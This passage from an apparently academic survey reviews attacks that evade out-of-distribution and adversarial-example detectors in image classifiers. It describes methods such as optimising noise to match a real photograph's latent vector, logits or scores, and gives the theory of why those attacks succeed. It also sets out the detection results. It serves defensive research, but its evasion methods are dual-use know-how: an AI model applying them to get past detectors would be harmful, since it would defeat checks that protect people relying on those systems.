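The added constant hardly changes the result for ordinary values of B, but it makes the derivative at zero finite. For p = 2 the derivative is 5 × 10¹⁹, and multiplying it by zero gives zero. Liang and colleagues used this formula only to generate the images and calculated the final scores with the original formula. The fix worked for p from 1 to 5 but failed above that, so they limited the detector to p = 5. They justified the limit by noting that the Gram detector already outperformed the Mahalanobis detector at that setting.

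Similar problems affect defences against adversarial examples. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that applied log(exp(y)) to its outputs. This should change nothing, but it made the gradients unstable, and removing the step broke the defence. When attackers cannot remove or rewrite a step, they often keep it in the forward pass and use the derivative of a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Feather and colleagues did much the same with the ReLU when they made model metamers.

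### Matching logits from a real image

Several matching attacks start from a real photograph and aim to change its predicted class without triggering a detector. Two of them targeted a defence that Kevin Roth and colleagues proposed in 2019, which adds random noise to an image and measures how the gaps between the logits change. Noise often moves ordinary adversarial examples back towards their true class, while unaltered images are more stable.

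Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, evaded this defence with a logit mimicry attack. Instead of choosing one target sample, they averaged the logits of all validation images that the classifier assigned to a class, once without noise (h) and once with noise (h′). For an altered image x and noise δ, the attack minimises

0.25 ‖l(x) − h‖ + 0.75 ‖l(x + δ) − h′‖

where l gives the logits. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 of the pixel range, the defence detected at most 2.2% of the attacks at a threshold that flagged 5% of unaltered images. A small neural network that used the clean and noisy logits as its input detected at most 1.6%. Simply making a standard attack robust to noise was much less effective: the original defence still detected 49% to 88% of those images, depending on the noise level.

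An average of many logit vectors need not equal the logits of any real image, so the coverage rule gives no guarantee here. When Hosseini and colleagues retrained their detector on mimicry examples, it detected 62.7% of them. They then added the detector's loss to the attack, and detection fell to 1.7%. After 25 rounds of retraining against new attacks, the detector caught 83.1% of the plain mimicry examples but only 2.9% of the adaptive ones.

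Tramèr and colleagues matched the logits of one real image from another class, again on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The attack always fooled the classifier. The defence detected 17% of the attacks with one noise source and 10% with ten combined. Combining ten sources required more lenient thresholds to avoid extra false alarms.

They explain the success by splitting the defence's score into two parts. The first is large when the classifier is unusually confident, as it is after an attack that maximises its error. The second is large when noise easily changes the prediction, as it does after an attack that stops just across the boundary between two classes. Copying a real image's logits gives the altered image ordinary confidence, which lowers the first part but not the second, because the attack doesn't match the logits the classifier produces when noise is added. When Tramèr and colleagues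 averaged the matching loss over noisy copies of the image, detection fell to 0%. They expect logit matching to be less effective on classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, whose logits are harder to move to a chosen target.

### Matching distributions at every layer

Matching real data at one layer can leave obvious differences at others. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar et al., 2022) studies this problem with detectors that test whether a whole set of images differs statistically from real data. Its statistical indistinguishability attack copies the distribution of many real samples instead of pairing each image with one target.

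The attack alters 250 images at a time. It compares their features with those of a random "guide set" of real images by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which has the squared form

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are features of altered images, b and b′ are features of guide images, and k is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as two vectors move apart. If the two groups have the same distribution, the average similarity within each group equals the average similarity between them, and the MMD is zero. The full loss is the classification error for the desired class plus the MMD at every layer, multiplied by a weight γ. The attack minimises this loss with 200 steps of PGD, keeping the L∞ norm of the perturbation within 0.03.

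Kaya and colleagues first attacked one layer at a time on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Attacking layer 5 reduced detection at that layer to 3%, but a detector at layer 14 still flagged every set of the same images. Attacking all layers together reduced detection to between 0% and 3% at each layer when the detector had 100 images, and 97% of the images still got the desired class. Raising γ from 32 to 128 made the images slightly harder to detect, but only 58% then got the desired class.

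Matching a single target at all layers worked less well, with detection averaging 78% and remaining at 100% for some layers. Kaya and colleagues suggest that no single target suits every layer, because images that are close at one layer are often far apart at another. The rank correlation between distances was 0.77 for layers 2 and 5, but 0.16 for layers 2 and 14. Their own attack can approach different real images at different layers. For a picture of a candle that it turned into a "bow tie", the closest real image was an orange at layer 7, a lampshade at layer 12 and a bow tie at layer 17. This comparison concerns small changes to photographs, and allowing larger changes might make a single target easier to match.

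The coverage rule also applies to distributions. If q has the same distribution over the OOD images as over the in-distribution images, so does every score computed from q. The detector then accepts both sets at the same rate, so FPR95 is 95%. Kaya and colleagues got this result against ReAct, an OOD detector that caps large latent entries before computing the energy score. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and photographs of house numbers as the OOD data, the attack raised ReAct's FPR95 from 19% to 95% by changing each colour value in the photographs by at most 0.01.

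Four detectors of single adversarial examples also did worse than under ordinary PGD. At 95% detection, their false positive rates rose from 34–83% to 88–95%, and random guessing would give 95%.

A large enough sample can still expose the attack. The strongest set-based detector flagged 78% of sets when it had 1,000 images for its test and another 1,000 for tuning, although 50 had been enough to detect standard attacks. The attack is also weaker against an unknown classifier. When Kaya and colleagues generated the images on one ResNet-50 and tested them on another, only 46% were assigned the desired class, and testing the best layer detected 84% of sets of 100 images.

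### Attacks on several layers since 2025

Matching each layer's distribution separately does not ensure that the features are consistent across layers. An image that resembles an orange at one layer and a bow tie at another could pass every single-layer test and still have an unusual combination of features.

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that compares layers in this way. Small networks, trained only on unaltered images, reconstruct the features of earlier layers from the final latent vector. Large errors, especially at only a few layers, suggest an attack. The detector also checks how much the output changes when the image is altered slightly. Matching only the latent vector should do badly against this detector, because the reconstruction would resemble the target's early features while the real early features would still be those of noise.

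An attacker can include the detector's score in the loss. Yun and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, starting from correctly classified photographs. At a threshold that flagged 5% of unaltered images, between 77% and 79% of the attacks both changed the predicted class and evaded the detector. When the classifier had been trained against adversarial examples, fewer than 7% did.

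Borji found that an attack could evade detectors at two layers at once. When he pulled only the final latent vector of a ResNet-18 towards the training data, a Mahalanobis detector at an earlier layer still flagged 22% of his heavily altered images. When he pulled both layers towards the training data, detection fell to 0% at each, and every image kept its class. He did not need the detector's exact parameters, since a final-layer detector fitted to separate data also failed.

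Adding conditions can also require conflicting changes to the pixels. Yun and colleagues compared the gradient for changing the class with the gradient for reducing the reconstruction score on 1,000 attacked images. The gradients pointed in partly opposite directions for 99.8% of the images, with a median cosine of −0.76. A matching attack on noise avoids this particular conflict because it has no original class to move away from and its target sample satisfies the conditions at every layer.

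## Why very different inputs share a representation

A matching attack can succeed only if some image close to the starting image has the target's latent vector. Liang and colleagues argue that such images exist because a classifier compresses its input heavily. Compression forces many images to share a vector, but whether any image close to a noise image has a photograph's vector depends on how the network compresses, which depends on its training.

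### Counting images and vectors

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values of 8 bits each, or 1,204,224 bits. ResNet-18's latent vector has 512 entries of 32 bits each, or 16,384 bits. There are therefore 2^1,204,224 possible images but at most 2^16,384 vectors, an average of at least 2^1,187,840 images per vector. Almost all possible images look like static, because random pixel values hardly ever form a picture.

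Compression alone doesn't show that a detector must fail. An encoder could give each photograph its usual vector and every other image a vector of zeros. It would compress as much as ResNet-18 does, but OOD images would share a representation only with each other, so a detector could recognise them perfectly by looking for the zeros.

The same example shows that OOD inputs don't need separate vectors, since they can all share one. This answers Liang and colleagues' claim that adding OOD samples to the training set cannot make an encoder robust because there are too many of them to fit into the latent space. The hard part is getting a network to learn to map all OOD inputs to one vector from a limited number of training samples.

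In the last version of their paper, from January 2021, they complete the argument by assuming that the encoder maps OOD inputs to the latent space independently and uniformly at random. The inputs would then cover nearly all of that space, including the vectors of real photographs. ResNet-18 does not behave like this, because each entry of its latent vector is an average of ReLU outputs and so is never negative. Only about one in 2^512 random vectors has no negative entry.

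Matching attacks work because real encoders are not random, so the assumption of a random mapping also can't explain them. Changing each colour value of a noise image by at most one level out of 256 gives about 2^238,581 variants. Under a random mapping, these would almost certainly include an exact match for every target, but an attacker couldn't find it. Changing any pixel would produce an unrelated vector, so the attacker would have no gradient to follow, and a blind search would take about 2^16,384 attempts.

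The first version of the paper called classification-based OOD detection "theoretically ineffective". The last version says only that it has no theoretical guarantee. Counting dimensions supports only this weaker claim, because the dimensions allow OOD inputs and photographs to have the same vectors but don't require it.

### Directions that leave the features unchanged

Linear algebra gives a more concrete picture. Suppose the encoder is a single matrix, so that z = Wx. The null space of W contains every vector η with Wη = 0, and adding such a vector to an image leaves the features unchanged:

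W(x + η) = Wx + Wη = Wx

A matrix with 512 rows and 150,528 columns has a null space of at least 150,016 dimensions. In the four-pixel example, where the encoder adds the pixels in pairs, the null space contains (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1). Subtracting 0.4 times the first vector and 0.3 times the second from the striped target (0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2) gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). This turns the stripes an even grey but leaves z at (1, 1).

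Valid pixel values limit the size of the added vector, although Liang and colleagues say an attacker can make it arbitrarily large, until the image looks like garbage. In the example, the first pair of pixels can move by at most 0.9 in one direction and 0.1 in the other before a value leaves the range from 0 to 1.

A ReLU network is not linear, but it consists of linear pieces. Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, describe how the input space divides into regions with flat sides, called polytopes. Within one polytope P, the same units are active for every input, and the network equals

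f(x) = A_P x + b_P

Moving an image along the null space of A_P therefore leaves the output unchanged until the image reaches the edge of the polytope. Beyond the edge, a different matrix applies, so the path has to change direction to keep the output the same. Behrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a layer of 100 ReLU units that takes handwritten digits as input. They turned an image of a "3" into a "6" and into a "4" without changing any of the layer's outputs.

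Changing an input along some directions never affects what a network computes, while other directions have no effect only at particular inputs. Bradshaw (2026) notes in *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back* that, in a ReLU network, the directions that never matter form the null space of the first weight matrix. He cites an experiment by Li and Short, who replaced the part of an image lying in this null space. People could not recognise the result, but the network classified it exactly as before.

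There may be no input direction that leaves ResNet-18's representation unchanged for every image, because the network's first layer has over five times as many outputs as inputs. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* shows that a ReLU layer can give every input a different output if it has at least twice as many outputs as inputs. The network loses information later, when the feature maps shrink to 25,088 values, arranged as 512 channels of 7 by 7, and each channel is averaged to a single number. Moving activity between the 49 positions in a channel leaves its average unchanged. Around a typical input, the images with exactly the same latent vector form a surface of at least 150,016 dimensions, but the directions along that surface vary from image to image.

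### From a shared vector to a nearby match

Close to every noise image, there are pairs of different inputs that share a representation. If images have more than 512 dimensions, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem implies that any continuous encoder with 512 outputs gives the same vector to two opposite points on any small sphere centred on the image. But both points are noise, and the theorem doesn't imply that a photograph's vector is near the one they share.

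How much the attacker must change the image depends on how strongly the features respond to the pixels. Within one polytope, the shortest change that moves z by Δ has length at most ‖Δ‖/σ, where σ is the smallest nonzero singular value of A_P. This is the factor by which the network scales the image changes that affect z least, excluding those in the null space. In the four-pixel example, σ is √2, so a latent gap of 0.447 requires a change of 0.447/√2 = 0.316, the distance found earlier. In a real network, the attack usually crosses many polytopes, so the formula gives only a local estimate.

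The same matrix helps explain why gradient descent tends to work. Within a polytope, A_P is the matrix ∂f/∂x in the gradient of the matching loss. If its 512 rows are linearly independent, the gradient is zero only when the vectors match exactly, so the search cannot stall inside a polytope before reaching a match. Independence is plausible with 150,528 columns, but it fails if a latent entry's units are all off. The search can also get stuck at the edge of the budget, at the limits of the pixel range or at a kink between polytopes. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

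Optimised noise can closely match a real image's latent vector because the classifier is both very sensitive and very invariant. It is sensitive because a small change to the pixels of the starting image moves the latent vector a long way, and invariant because the result has almost the same latent vector as the target despite enormous pixel differences. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes how any adversarial example can illustrate either failure, depending on which image it is compared with.

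### Invertible models fail too

Glow also fails, even though it does not compress its input, so dimension reduction cannot be the whole cause. Glow gives every image its own latent vector, which contains 12,288 numbers for a face image of 64 by 64 pixels, so an attacker who matched the whole vector exactly would get the target image back.

A likelihood detector does not use the whole vector, though. It uses one number:

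log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

Here p_Z is a simple distribution over latent vectors, and the determinant corrects for how the model stretches space around x. If p_Z is a standard normal distribution, its density depends only on the vector's length. In two dimensions, (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5, so they have the same density. In 12,288 dimensions, the images with a given likelihood typically form a surface of 12,287 dimensions.

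A single number is also easy to match near the starting image. If the allowed ball contains one image with a higher likelihood than the target and one with a lower likelihood, some image on the straight line between them has exactly the target's likelihood. Liang and colleagues started from a coloured spiral and matched the likelihoods of 160 faces, so the detector had almost no way to distinguish the resulting images from the faces.

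There are two proposed explanations for Glow's failure. The first is that training images are so sparse in a high-dimensional space that there are many "holes" between their latent vectors, where an attacker can place an OOD image. The second is that Glow has no mechanism to prevent it from generating images that are not faces. Both may be true, but the attack can be explained without them. Even a perfect density model gives many different images the same probability, and the attack on the score does not require the altered image's latent vector to be near any face's.

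Jacobsen and colleagues showed even more clearly that an invertible network can give very different images the same score. They built an invertible ImageNet classifier whose first 1,000 latent numbers are the logits. The remaining numbers play no part in the classification, although the network needs them to reconstruct the image. The classifier's error rate was 29.5%, slightly lower than ResNet-18's 30.4%. They then combined the logits of one image with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the same logits as the first.

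With an invertible encoder, finding a very different input with the same logits requires no search, because the inverse gives one directly. Invertibility therefore does not protect a detector that ignores most of the encoder's output. Matching the logits by gradient descent on ResNet-152, which is not invertible, revealed the same failure.

### What training gives a classifier no reason to keep

A classifier learns by reducing cross-entropy, an error that is small when the correct class has a high probability. It can do this using any features that predict the label well enough. If ears suffice to separate the cats and dogs in the training set, the network can reach a low error without detecting fur, legs or a body. *Position* (2025), which argues that supervised classifiers answer the wrong question for OOD detection, describes a cat-dog classifier that confidently misclassifies an aeroplane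 because the aeroplane contains features that distinguish cats from dogs.

In *Adversarial Attack Type I*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018) distinguish unnecessary features, which a classifier uses but a person would not, from missing features, which a person uses but the classifier does not. Changing an unnecessary feature produces an ordinary adversarial example. Changing a missing feature produces what they call a Type I example, in which the picture really changes but the classifier's answer stays the same.

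Their example with spheres shows that a nearly perfect classifier can fail to respond when an input moves from one class to the other. The inputs have 100 dimensions and lie on an inner sphere of radius 0.8 or an outer sphere of radius 1. A network with 90 hidden units learned to distinguish the spheres with an error rate below 0.01%, although it cannot respond to ten of the dimensions. On ordinary data, the other 90 are enough to separate the spheres because they contain, on average, nine-tenths of the squared length, which is about 0.58 for the inner sphere and 0.90 for the outer one. But raising each of the ten ignored values to about 0.2 moves a typical inner point to the outer sphere without changing the network's output, a failure that more test data of the same kind would hardly ever reveal.

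A matching attack is easier than most Type I attacks because an attacker who starts from noise doesn't need to produce a convincing picture. Tang and colleagues wanted the altered image to be a convincing example of another class, so they searched through a generative model instead of changing pixels directly. In *Type I Attack for Generative Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues let images become meaningless. They pushed an image away from the original while keeping an autoencoder's reconstruction nearly the same. For handwritten digits, the root-mean-square difference per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.611 between the altered inputs and the originals, but only 0.059 between their reconstructions.

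Jacobsen and colleagues express the cause in terms of mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. Let z_s be their invertible classifier's logits, z_n the unused numbers and y the label. Since the network loses nothing,

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

Cross-entropy training increases the first term, but z_n can still contain further evidence about the class, which the classifier ignores. The proposed remedy adds a second classifier that tries to predict the label from z_n, and trains the network to make it fail. A theorem shows that all label information then remains available in the logits after a shift in the data, under three assumptions: the second classifier ends up with no information about the label, the shift does not make z_n informative again, and z_s and z_n together reveal no more about the label than they do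 separately. Because the theorem concerns information about labels, it guarantees nothing about noise, which has no correct label.

A classifier has to ignore lighting, position and background to recognise a dog in a new photograph. This becomes a problem when it also ignores differences that matter to people, which Feather and colleagues tested by showing people model metamers. Tang and colleagues warn that defending against ordinary adversarial examples by making a classifier less sensitive may make Type I attacks easier.

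### Collapsed features

The loss of information should be greatest when all the training images are of one kind. A classifier of diseases in X-rays never needs to record that its input is an X-ray. In December 2025, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, turned this observation into a theorem. They divide an image into class features x_y, which determine the label, and domain features x_d, which show what kind of image it is. The theorem concludes that

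I(x_d; z) = 0

so the latent vector contains no information about the domain.

This conclusion needs strong assumptions. The class and domain features must be independent, all training images must come from one domain, and the latent vector must keep everything needed for the label and as little else as possible. Real training does not enforce complete compression. The theorem also does not establish how an encoder treats OOD inputs, because mutual information depends on the distribution of the data. An encoder that ignores x_d throughout the training data may still respond to a value of x_d that never occurred there.

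The experiments show that the network loses only some of the information about the domain. On a ResNet-50 fine-tuned to classify images of colon tissue, the FPR95 on images from other domains was 53.0% for the maximum softmax probability, 70.7% for the energy score and only 12.5% for a Mahalanobis detector. The Mahalanobis result would be impossible if the latent vector had lost all information about the domain, so much of the failure lies in the logits. *Domain Feature Collapse* acknowledges that the experiments do not measure mutual information directly. Good detection proves that the information is present, but poor detection can also mean that the detector uses it badly.

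In March 2026, the same team gave a geometric account. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) measured how many directions account for most of the variation in the latent vectors. The vectors had 2,048 entries, but on six of eight single-domain datasets the effective number of directions was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. In the extreme case, called neural collapse, all training images of a class have the same latent vector. Images of rocks and of garbage vary much more within each class and did not collapse in this way. Their ratios were about 62 and 13.

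The paper bounds how different the scores of ID and OOD inputs can be. For a nearest-neighbour detector, the average difference between the two score distributions is at most

L(ε + 4τ²)

where L is at most 1. Here ε is not an attack budget but the difference between ID and OOD inputs inside the subspace that separates the classes, and τ² limits how much of a latent vector lies outside it. When both are small, the detector has little to work with. A similar bound holds for logit scores if the last layer barely responds to directions outside the subspace. For the Mahalanobis score, OOD inputs as well as ID samples must have little outside it.

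Real OOD inputs met this last condition only approximately. In 28 of 30 runs on the six collapsed datasets, they had more of their latent vector outside the subspace than ID samples did, so some signal remains in directions that most detectors make little use of. Also training the network to imitate parts of a broader model's features preserved more of this signal and lowered the FPR95 of three distance-based detectors by 11 to 13 percentage points on average.

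Both papers study ordinary OOD images, not optimised ones. They are most relevant to narrow classifiers, such as the lung-scan classifier that Liang and colleagues also attacked. ImageNet has almost no domain features by the definition in *Domain Feature Collapse*, because its classes cover so many kinds of image. The theorem therefore cannot explain the attack on the ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet.

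Training a classifier on latent vectors labelled ID or OOD directly tests whether the vectors lack the information needed to tell the two groups apart. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, November 2026) ran this test on networks that predict the properties of materials. All 15 detectors had a mean AUROC close to 0.5, and the best reached 0.531. In some settings the trained classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the detectors had missed a signal in the vectors. In others the classifier failed too, so a better detector of the same kind would probably not help. An attack that matches latent vectors exactly creates this second situation deliberately.

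### Encoders that preserve distance

A guarantee against matching would need a lower limit on how much the encoder shrinks distances. Suppose that for some constant c > 0 and all images x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≥ c ‖x − x′‖

If the starting image is a distance D from the target and the budget is ε, the optimised image is still at least D − ε from the target. Its latent error is therefore at least c(D − ε), however long the attack runs.

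For uniform random noise with 150,528 values between 0 and 1, the L2 distance D to any target image is typically at least √(150,528/12) = 112. If the attack can move the noise by at most 12, the remaining distance is at least 100. An encoder that kept latent distances at least c = 0.1 times the input distances would therefore keep the two latent vectors at least 10 apart.

An invertible network can still represent very different inputs almost identically, and an attacker needs only a near match. Behrmann and colleagues discuss an ImageNet network that loses no information before its last layer but is so insensitive in many directions that large changes to the image barely alter its features. Replacing ReLU with an activation that gives different outputs for different inputs has a similar effect, because it turns exact invariance into near-invariance.

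The same problem affects a remedy that Liang and colleagues proposed in the first version of their paper. They suggested training an invertible network to map ID samples to vectors whose entries after the first ten are all zero, and generating enough ID samples to fill that ten-dimensional space completely. Any OOD input would then need a non-zero entry after the tenth. But without a lower limit on shrinkage, that entry could be small enough to fall within the error a practical detector has to tolerate. The researchers call the method's drawback "very obvious".

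A lower limit that holds for all images requires every image to have a unique vector, so a continuous encoder needs at least 150,528 outputs, 294 times as many as ResNet-18's latent vector has. ReLU layers need more outputs than inputs. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) constructs layers that lose no information with exactly twice as many outputs as inputs. A simple design outputs both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and subtracting the second from the first recovers x. According to *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer* (2026), layers with random weights need to be even wider.

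The limits also multiply from layer to layer. If each of eight layers can halve some distance, the guarantee for the whole network is only c = 1/256, and the guaranteed latent gap in the example falls from 10 to about 0.4. The guarantee also applies only up to the latent vector. A last layer that reduces 150,528 numbers to 1,000 logits has a large null space, so an attacker could still match the logits.

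Even a detector that uses the whole latent vector would have a problem, because pixel distance is a poor measure of difference in content. Halving the brightness of a photograph whose pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5 moves it by 0.25 × √150,528 = 97, almost as far as the gap between the noise and the target. The encoder would have to place the dim and bright versions at least 9.7 apart, although they show the same thing. A detector strict enough to reject the noise might then reject the dimmed photograph too. A more useful limit would apply to a distance under which the two photographs are close and the noise is far away, but defining that distance is much the same problem as detecting OOD inputs.

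## How success is measured, and what each detector scored

Only an experiment can show how closely gradient descent matches a real classifier's latent vectors. Liang and colleagues measured how far each optimised image was from its target in the latent space, and how well the detector's score still separated the optimised images from real ones.

### How close the match is

The matching error is the MAPE, or mean absolute percentage error:

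MAPE(z_out) = mean(|z_out − z_in|) / max(|z_in|)

The usual formula of that name divides each error by the corresponding target entry. That would fail here because a ReLU network's latent vector can contain zeros, so Liang and colleagues divide the average error by the target's largest entry instead.

Their targets were 1,000 ImageNet photographs from 200 categories. They attacked ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, a 121-layer classifier with 1,024 latent entries. On both classifiers, most MAPE values were below 0.1%, whether the attack started from a chest X-ray, a CT scan or noise. They found the same for a classifier that detects COVID-19 in lung scans, with 400 targets, and for a traffic-sign classifier, with 12,630. They also matched 968 retinal scans, starting from a photograph of the back of the eye. They chose this starting image because an eye clinic might use both kinds of picture.

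The MAPE between two unrelated photographs can be well below 100%. If their latent entries differ by 1 on average and the target's largest entry is 10, the MAPE is 10%, so an error of 0.1% is a hundredth of the distance between them. Liang and colleagues don't report the MAPE between unrelated photographs, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

An average can also hide a single bad entry. Suppose the target is (10, 1, 1, 0) and the copy is (10, 1, 1, 0.04). The MAPE is only 0.01/10 = 0.1%, but a unit that was off in the photograph is now on. A Mahalanobis detector would react strongly if that unit rarely varies in the training data.

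The test that Feather and colleagues applied to their model metamers has a built-in comparison. They drew 1,000,000 random pairs of natural images or sounds from the training data and measured how similar the activations in each pair were. A metamer had to fall outside this range on all three of the following measures:

- Spearman's ρ, which compares the rank order of the activations.
- Pearson's R², which measures how well a straight line relates the two sets of activations.
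- The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is 10 log₁₀(Σx² / Σ(x − y)²) decibels for original activations x and metamer activations y.

The SNR catches errors that the correlations miss. If a copy has every activation doubled, both of its correlations are perfect, but its SNR is 0 dB because the error is as large as the signal. Such a copy would also have different logits. Two vectors of equal length at an angle of 60 degrees also have an SNR of 0 dB. A copy with a relative error of 1% has an SNR of 40 dB.

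The metamer also had to keep the original's class label. For images, the label was one of 16 broad categories, so a metamer of one dog breed could be classified as another breed and still pass. Very few metamers passed the three similarity measures but failed the label rule, so the rule made little difference.

This test is stricter than MAPE mainly because it has a pass mark, not necessarily because it demands a closer match. If a latent vector's largest entry is five times its root mean square and the errors are all of similar size, a MAPE of 0.1% corresponds to a relative error of 0.5% and an SNR of 46 dB, which random pairs are unlikely to reach. But Liang and colleagues set no pass mark, and "most" allows for a minority of poor matches. It would be best to apply such a rule to attacks and report the share of images that fail it. Feather and colleagues could discard their failures because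 they were selecting stimuli for an experiment, whereas a failed attack is a success for the detector.

### The AUROC results

Liang and colleagues tested nine detection methods. Besides those already described, these included Outlier Exposure, which trains the classifier on an extra set of OOD images, and a confidence-calibrated classifier, which trains on OOD images that a second network generates. Another method corrects Glow's likelihood for image complexity, measured by the size of the image as a compressed PNG file. In the table, SVHN is a dataset of house numbers and CelebA is a dataset of faces.

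| Detector | ID data | Quantity matched | Starting image | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, ResNet-18 | ImageNet | Latent vector | Noise | 0.500 |
| | | | X-ray | 0.643 |
| | | | CT scan | 0.633 |
| Maximum softmax probability, DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | Latent vector | Noise | 0.500 |
| | | | X-ray | 0.638 |
| | | | CT scan | 0.651 |
| ODIN | CIFAR-10 | Logits after preprocessing | Noise | 0.500 |
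| Mahalanobis, several layers | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Score | Noise | 0.500, 0.500 |
| The same, without preprocessing | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Joined features | Noise | 0.467, 0.604 |
| The same, with preprocessing | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Joined features before preprocessing | Noise | 0.179, 0.377 |
| Outlier Exposure | SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Logits | Noise | 0.500 for each |
| Deep Ensemble | CIFAR-10 | Joined logits of six networks | Noise | 0.500 |
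| Confidence-calibrated classifier | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | Latent vector | Noise | 0.501, 0.576 |
| Gram matrices | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Score | Noise | 0.500, 0.500 |
| Glow with input complexity | CelebA | Score | Colour spiral | 0.500 |
| JEM, log p(x) | CIFAR-10 | Logits | Colour spiral | 0.559 |
| JEM, maximum softmax probability | CIFAR-10 | Logits | Colour spiral | 0.513 |
| JEM, size of the gradient of log p(x) | CIFAR-10 | Logits | Colour spiral | 0.203 |

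The X-ray, CT and spiral runs did not start from noise. For JEM, Liang and colleagues tried noise first, but many of the resulting images looked like CIFAR-10 pictures.

The attack failed against a tenth method, Certified Certain Uncertainty, which models the training data directly in pixel space. Liang and colleagues give no AUROC for it.

ODIN's 0.500 covers 16 combinations of four temperatures and four preprocessing strengths, but at most four of these are separate tests. The temperature is a constant that divides the logits, so once the logits match, the scores match at every temperature.

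The Deep Ensemble was also a substitute, because the method's inventors had released no trained models. Liang and colleagues instead assembled six CIFAR-10 networks from a later project on adversarial training. This probably made the attack harder, because such networks resist small changes to the input.

Liang and colleagues do not explain how they got the Glow result when the size of a PNG file has no useful gradient. The likelihood alone would be enough, because an attacker can recompute the file size after every step and adjust the likelihood to compensate.

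### Values other than 0.5

Liang and colleagues describe the nine methods' AUROC values as close to 0.5, which is accurate for most of the table but not for values such as 0.179, 0.203 and 0.651.

The X-ray and CT runs had AUROCs of 0.633 to 0.651, although most of their latent vectors matched to within 0.1%. One possible explanation is that a share q of the images failed completely and scored below every photograph, while the rest matched exactly. The AUROC would then be 0.5 + q/2, which puts q between 27% and 30%, consistent with most images matching well. These runs also had a smaller budget than the noise runs, which makes failures more likely.

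In the second case, every image matches closely but has slightly less confidence than its target. A tiny difference in score affects AUROC as much as a large one. If a share g of the photographs had practically the same confidence, a slight loss in all their copies would raise the AUROC to 0.5 + g²/2. To reach 0.64, slightly more than half of the photographs would need practically the same confidence. This seems unlikely for ImageNet, where confidence varies widely. It is more plausible for the confidence-calibrated classifier on CIFAR-10, where a share of 39% would explain the 0.576. An FPR95 or a list of the differences between paired scores would have distinguished the two cases, but Liang and colleagues report neither.

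The Mahalanobis values are low because the detector's preprocessing changes each pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance. A small step reduces the distance by roughly the step size times the sum of the absolute values of its derivatives with respect to the pixels. The optimised noise ended up with smaller distances than the photographs, which suggests that its distances are more sensitive to small pixel changes.

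A defender gains only a little from this reversed order. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.179 means the optimised images score 1.3 standard deviations higher than the real ones on average. A detector that rejects the lowest 5% of real images would accept 99.8% of the optimised ones. A two-sided detector, which rejects the lowest and highest 2.5% of real images, would reject about 25% of the optimised ones.

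A two-sided test still rejects low scores, so it remains useful on ordinary OOD images, unlike a score with its sign flipped. But the improvement would not last, because an attacker who knew about the preprocessing could include it in the matched function, as Liang and colleagues did for ODIN.

On JEM, the optimised images nearly matched real data on two of the three scores, log p(x) and the maximum softmax probability, with AUROCs of 0.559 and 0.513. The logits determine both scores (log p(x) up to a constant), so an exact match of the logits would give 0.5 for each, and the differences from 0.5 reflect matching error. The attack did not match the gradient score, and its AUROC of 0.203 means that log p(x) was typically less sensitive to pixel changes around the optimised images than around real ones.

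### What the paired design can show

In these experiments, the target samples also form the comparison group, so a perfect match gives an AUROC of 0.5 however good the detector is. The many values of 0.500 therefore confirm that the optimisation worked, but they are not separate evidence of weaknesses in different detectors.

The values would look suspiciously regular in an unpaired experiment, but pairing removes most of the random variation. Without pairing, an AUROC of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.032 with 160 independent images in each group, as in the Glow test, so results such as 0.47 or 0.53 would be common. With 500 images per dataset, as in the Gram test, the standard error is 0.018.

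Small samples limit what the tests show about reliability. Even if the attack matched every image, its true failure rate could be nearly 2% for the 160 faces and about 0.6% for a set of 500 images, at the 95% confidence level. Liang and colleagues used so few images because both methods were slow to compute. They chose the faces at random but took the first 500 images of each CIFAR test set.

The design also understates what an attacker can achieve. Copying every photograph in a test set naturally gives an AUROC of 0.5, but a real attacker can avoid targets that the detector would reject. If someone copied only the highest-scoring 10% of the photographs, the AUROC would be 0.05 and the FPR95 would be 100%.

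The table also gives no baseline AUROC for the starting images before optimisation. *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, published the same year (2020), provides a partial baseline. In that study, a Mahalanobis detector for CIFAR-10 accepted none of 1,000 images of Gaussian noise and none of 1,000 images of uniform noise at the 95% threshold. Plain noise was thus easy for this kind of detector to reject, and the attack succeeded because the noise was optimised. The same detector accepted about three quarters of a set of ordinary photographs from the internet without any attack.

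### Detectors published since

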